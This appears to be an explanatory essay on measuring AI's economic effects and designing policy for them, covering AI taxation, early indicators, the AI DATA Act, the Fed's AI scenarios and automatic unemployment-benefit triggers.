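A general tax on profits needs no attribution, because a company pays more when its profits rise, whether or not AI is the cause. A special tax on AI income would require officials to separate the income due to AI from a company's other income. That would be easy for a chatbot subscription, hard for an office program with AI features, and close to impossible for a bank that lends more accurately because it uses AI.

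Such a tax would also raise little at first if it covered only AI products. Worldwide sales of AI software and services were about $72 billion in 2025, so a 10 percent tax on them would have raised about $7 billion. Sales have grown quickly since then, but a government that wants a share of the gains would probably do better to tax profits wherever they appear.

People debating AI policy already rely on very different claims about AI's economic effects. Most of the claims in the table come from Equitable Growth's review.

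| Who | Claim | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI could soon push unemployment to record levels | Large programmes for displaced workers |
| An MIT research group on the future of work | As few as 1 to 2 percent of workers may lose their jobs to AI in 20 years | Relying on ordinary benefits |
| OpenAI | AI will bring unprecedented growth in the long run | Leaving the industry alone, or taxing its gains |
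| Marc Andreessen | Regulation could limit AI's economic impact | Few limits |
| Daron Acemoglu | Deregulation does not by itself spur innovation, and clear rules attract investment | Limits that need not cost growth |

Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that Andreessen made his claim at the Fed's conference in November. Amodei and OpenAI sell AI and Andreessen invests in it, so all three gain if people expect its effects to be large. They may still be right, but lawmakers should want other evidence for their claims.

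Better attribution of past growth would not settle the argument over limits on AI development. Under a limit on training more powerful models, firms would keep using and adopting existing ones. Anthropic's estimate of 1.0 to 1.2 points a year assumes that models never improve, so it roughly describes growth under such a limit. The limit would prevent the extra growth from models that nobody has built yet, which past productivity figures can't measure. The main benefit supporters claim is lower risk, which growth figures don't measure either.

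The losses from limiting data centre construction are easier to estimate, because economists can measure construction sooner than AI's other effects. Furman simulates a loss of about half a percentage point of growth in the first year after the boom ends. That figure is a starting point, but part of the loss comes from a fall in share prices, which a limit on construction might not cause.

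## How can governments act before the cause is settled?

Detailed industry figures for 2028 should arrive around 2030, and economists will probably still be arguing about them. Governments can shorten that wait with better data. They can also plan for several outcomes, or write rules that take effect when an indicator crosses an agreed threshold, whatever the cause.

### The earliest signs

In July 2026 Soto and colleagues assembled public indicators for tracking AI through the American economy. They arranged the indicators in the order in which earlier general-purpose technologies took effect. Those technologies first improved and got cheaper, then firms invested in them and adopted them, and productivity and jobs changed last.

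The earliest indicators concern AI itself. METR measures software tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and estimates that the length of task AI models can complete half the time has been doubling every several months. Export prices for Korean memory chips show whether a key input is becoming scarce, because two Korean companies supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. The table covers the main indicators for the later stages.

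| Indicator | How often | What it would show first | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Monthly | The building boom slowing, before server purchases fall | Most of a data centre's value is in its equipment |
| Investment in computers | Quarterly | Spending on servers | Includes ordinary office computers |
| Census Bureau business survey | Every two weeks | AI spreading to more firms | Doesn't show how much each firm uses it |
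| Output per hour in industries grouped by AI exposure | Quarterly | Gains from using AI | The groups may have had different trends anyway |
| Young people's unemployment | Monthly | Firms hiring fewer beginners | Also rises whenever hiring is weak |
| Layoffs and openings in the information sector | Monthly | Job losses in office work | Firms may stop hiring without laying anyone off |

These series would reveal the end of the construction boom within months. Gains from using AI would take longer to see. Soto and colleagues found that output per hour grew faster in the more exposed industries, but high-, medium- and low-exposure industries had all roughly kept to their earlier trends. They would treat a widening gap as early evidence of AI's effect, but with only three groups and noisy quarterly data, it could take years to become clear.

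Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary co-written by the economist Stephen Cecchetti, recommends watching the share of working hours in which people use AI. In a survey it cites, economists expected the speed of AI progress to make little difference to unemployment in 2030 but a large difference to the share of AI-assisted hours. Experts on a separate panel expect that share to reach roughly 18 percent by 2030. It was 6.3 percent in mid-2026, so it would have to rise by about three points a year, roughly five times its recent pace. Officials could therefore see within a year or two whether AI use was on the expected path, but not whether it was raising output.

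### What better statistics could save

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, is the main proposal in Congress for better measurement. It would write three existing kinds of labour survey into law: a monthly survey of hiring and layoffs, one on how people use their time, and one that follows the same people for years. The hiring survey would need enough detail by industry, occupation and area to assess how technology changes the demand for workers. The Census Bureau would add questions on AI and jobs to its business survey and publish the answers every quarter for ten years. The Labor and Commerce departments would publish an annual report on AI and the workforce.

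Two Republican senators and one Democrat introduced the bill on 10 June 2026. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where it appears to remain. It authorises "such sums as may be necessary", so even if it passes, Congress would still have to provide the money. In the sponsors' announcement, *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly), Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that the country spends billions on AI and "virtually nothing" on measuring its effects.

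The bill would help measure AI's effect on jobs more than its effect on growth. It would not improve the measurement of output, prices or firms' spending on AI services, where much of AI's contribution could be going unmeasured. Other proposals address this gap more directly. Brookings' *Counting AI* suggests an index that combines surveys with AI companies' usage records, and later a reform of the national accounts to identify AI capital and services separately. Money and Banking calls for the statistical agencies to link each firm's AI use to its prices, staffing and output, which nobody can do now.

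| Proposal | Gap it would close | Time it could save |
|---|---|---|
| Use the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey | Annual adoption figures arrive late | About three years on adoption |
| Ask the same AI questions every year, as Bureau of Economic Analysis economists recommend | New wording breaks the series | Perhaps a year after each change |
| AI DATA Act | Little detail on which occupations are losing work | Months on job losses, little on productivity |
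| Brookings index | Surveys count users, not how much they use | Perhaps a year on intensity of use |
| Link AI use to firms' output | Comparisons rest on a few broad sectors | About 18 months on productivity |

These savings are rough estimates. The three-year figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's comparison of industries, which appeared in February 2026 but ranked them by AI use in 2022. The Census Bureau's business survey reaches about 1.2 million firms, so it could support much finer rankings.

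The 18 months come from the same study. Its estimate for labour productivity had a standard error of 0.70 points after two years. Suppose linked data on thousands of firms halved that error to 0.35. Random error falls with the square root of time, so the linked data would reach 0.70 after six months, 18 months sooner. But if the firms that adopt AI are better run to begin with, more data would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

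CSIS calls better measurement a cheap hedge against budget errors that could run to trillions of dollars. That is a strong argument for funding it, but publishing data faster can't remove the quarterly swings that make a modest rise in trend growth slow to detect.

### The Fed's three paths

In November 2026, Kevin Warsh described three possible paths for the economy that Fed staff had produced with simplified models. *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) summarises them. In each case, something other than AI could produce similar figures.

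| Path | Growth | Unemployment | What else would look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners share the gains | Above its long-run average | Near full employment | An ordinary boom |
| AI displaces workers | Above its long-run average | Higher | A recovery in which firms are slow to hire |
| AI disappoints and share prices fall | A slowdown, then recovery without productivity gains | Higher | Most recessions that follow a market crash |

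Scenarios let officials prepare without agreeing on a forecast. The Fed can ask whether a planned interest rate would do serious damage in any scenario, and banks can check whether they would survive a fall in AI share prices. But officials still need evidence about which path the economy is on. Warsh gave no probabilities for the scenarios, and Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes him as saying the most accurate outcome is probably one the staff have not drawn.

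His list leaves out inflation, so a useful fourth path would be one in which construction pushes up prices for years before productivity improves. In a fifth, AI would add only a few tenths of a percentage point to growth, which is close to what the evidence so far suggests.

Staff would probably learn more from scenarios that vary how firms and workers respond to AI than from scenarios that vary how capable the models become. In the survey of economists, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy explained roughly 16 percent of the variation in forecasts of growth in 2030, about 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable AI will become.

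The Fed must still set interest rates, and its usual guides are unreliable. Money and Banking compared early estimates of the output gap with today's estimates for the same 111 quarters. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the early estimate had the wrong sign. From 2002 to 2014, every early estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. Under Taylor's rule, an error of that size would put the interest rate 0.75 points too low.

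The commentary suggests a rule that responds to changes in activity instead of its level. If officials underestimate the output gap by 1.5 points every quarter, their estimate of the change from one quarter to the next is still right, so the error doesn't affect the rule. The rule still goes wrong if officials misjudge trend growth, which AI may be changing. The commentary therefore recommends small moves in interest rates now and quick, decisive ones once the evidence favours one path. That seems sensible, though a committee that has moved cautiously for years may find it hard to recognise when to switch.

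### Rules that start by themselves

The United States already has a policy that starts when an indicator crosses a threshold, the Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970. Unemployed people who use up their regular benefits can get 13 or 20 more weeks if unemployment in their state is high enough. Nobody has to establish why it is high. The thresholds are so strict that the programme rarely starts. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it paid no benefits in any state in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress has passed nine temporary programmes to provide extra weeks of benefits.

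A lower threshold would start the benefits sooner but also set off more false alarms. Suppose a state's true unemployment rate stays at 4 percent, and the estimated three-month average is typically off by 0.3 points in either direction. One rule pays extra benefits whenever the average is at least 0.5 points above normal, and a stricter rule requires 1 point. Officials check once a quarter, or 40 times in ten years without a recession. In a recession, unemployment rises by 0.2 points a month, and the three-month average lags by a month.

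| | Threshold of 0.5 points | Threshold of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm at each check | 4.8% | 0.04% |
| False alarms in one state in ten calm years | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| False alarms in 50 such states | 96 | 1 |
| Months until the average crosses the threshold in a recession | 3.5 | 6 |

The lower threshold gets help to people two and a half months earlier but causes about 95 extra false alarms across the country in a decade. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022), in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, found a similar trade-off in real data. In their simulations of state triggers with these two thresholds, unemployment often stayed flat or fell after a trigger fired, especially with the lower threshold. Some of these false alarms came from early figures that statisticians later revised.

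Governments could keep the 0.5-point threshold with far fewer mistakes by using national unemployment, which statisticians measure more accurately. In about half the cases, state unemployment then rose by at least another point, and it never fell. The early trigger is valuable because national unemployment did not reach 6.5 percent, a common threshold, until ten months after the 2008 recession began.

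Whether 95 false alarms is too many depends on how much harm each one does. A false alarm that triggers unemployment benefits does modest harm, since the money still goes to people without work. Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis, in *The limited macroeconomic effects of unemployment benefit extensions*, studied cases in which errors in early data had lengthened benefits and found little effect on the wider economy. A false alarm that imposed a new tax or restricted firms' use of AI would do more damage, so those policies would need a stricter threshold.

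Automatic rules for extending unemployment benefits do not clearly target them better than Congress does. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that Congress's improvised extensions in the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions covered about as many weeks as the automatic proposals, and directed more of them to weak labour markets. But Congress was less reliable. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum number of extra weeks fell from 67 to zero. Jonathan Gruber, who worked on the study, argues in MIT's *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* that automatic triggers would remove this uncertainty at little extra cost, because Congress extends benefits anyway.

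### Does a trigger need to mention AI?

Two AI companies have proposed triggers for policy responses to AI's effects. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Anthropic (2026) would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger, because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. At about 5 percent unemployment, its framework recommends preparations such as savings accounts for all Americans and grants for training. At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance, add aid for industries that AI hits hardest, and support regulation that slows displacement. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and a universal basic income.

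OpenAI's version requires an answer to the question that economists can't yet settle, unless "AI-driven" turns out to mean something simpler. Anthropic's version avoids the question, which works well for unemployment insurance but badly for restrictions on AI. If an oil shock caused a recession and pushed unemployment to 10 percent, the framework's logic could lead officials to slow the adoption of AI even though it hadn't caused the job losses. The threshold also triggers action late. American unemployment has reached 10 percent only three times since 1948, and in the recession of 2008–09 it reached that level for only one month, after output had begun to recover.

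Officials could instead use a trigger that fires when unemployment rises while output grows faster than its long-run average. This would rule out most recessions and match Warsh's displacement path without mentioning AI. A trigger that required only some growth could give false alarms. It would have fired after the 2008–09 recession, when output was growing again but firms were still cutting hours, with no AI involved. However, the stricter trigger would miss AI displacement in a weak economy.

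An indicator is hard to game if the people who supply it have little to gain from its value. A single company can hardly change the national unemployment rate or workers' share of output, but it can easily change its own count of jobs lost to AI. If the count triggers a levy, managers will call the layoffs restructuring, and if investors like AI, managers will attribute other layoffs to it. A New York bill would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. Those reports could be useful for research, but they would make a poor trigger, as would usage records from AI companies that have to pay if usage is high.

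Governments can also put pressure on official statistics. President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Triggers give politicians another reason to care what the figures show, so triggers need data from independent statisticians and, ideally, from more than one source.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost jobs to imports, shows the risk of tying aid to the cause of a job loss. Its authorisation ran out in June 2022, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) now projects payments only for workers who had already qualified. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* nevertheless treats that kind of aid as the minimum starting point for people who lose jobs to AI. The Argument's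 *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers ordinary unemployment insurance, which exists in every state and responds to any shock.

The Argument makes the better case on helping people who lose jobs, but early evidence suggests that AI affects young workers mainly through slower hiring. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that workers must have earned enough, generally over 12 months, to qualify for benefits. A graduate who never gets a first job would get none, however well the trigger works. Help finding a first job could start when youth unemployment rises relative to that of older workers, a rule that also needn't mention AI.

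### Waiting and acting now

Philip Luck of CSIS wants the government to pay for better data before it spends the revenue it expects from AI. Michael Solon and the former senator Phil Gramm go further in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, arguing that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle.

Several supporters of Senator Kelly's bill to tax large technology companies and pay for retraining argue for acting early, in statements collected in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, wants legislators to "begin to act now". Jason Goldman, a former White House official who built internet platforms, says he saw policy come years after the consequences. Anthropic adds that savings accounts have to start before job losses are visible, because they need time to grow.

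Luck and Raimondo are talking about different decisions, so they disagree less than it seems. Congress could leave AI's gains out of its budget forecasts, as Luck's argument implies, and still improve help for workers. Gramm and Solon disagree with Raimondo more directly because they doubt that the help works at all. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic cites studies in which short training programmes tied to particular employers raised incomes, while results for traditional government retraining vary. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse job, did well in an American study but less well in Canada and Germany.

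Waiting makes most sense for policies that would be hard to reverse, such as permanent tax cuts paid for with expected AI revenue, and least sense for improvements to basic administration. Many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, and during the pandemic they took months to put emergency extensions into effect. If a state waits to replace its system until economists agree that AI is destroying jobs, the new one will be ready too late. Starting now would also leave the state better prepared for any recession.
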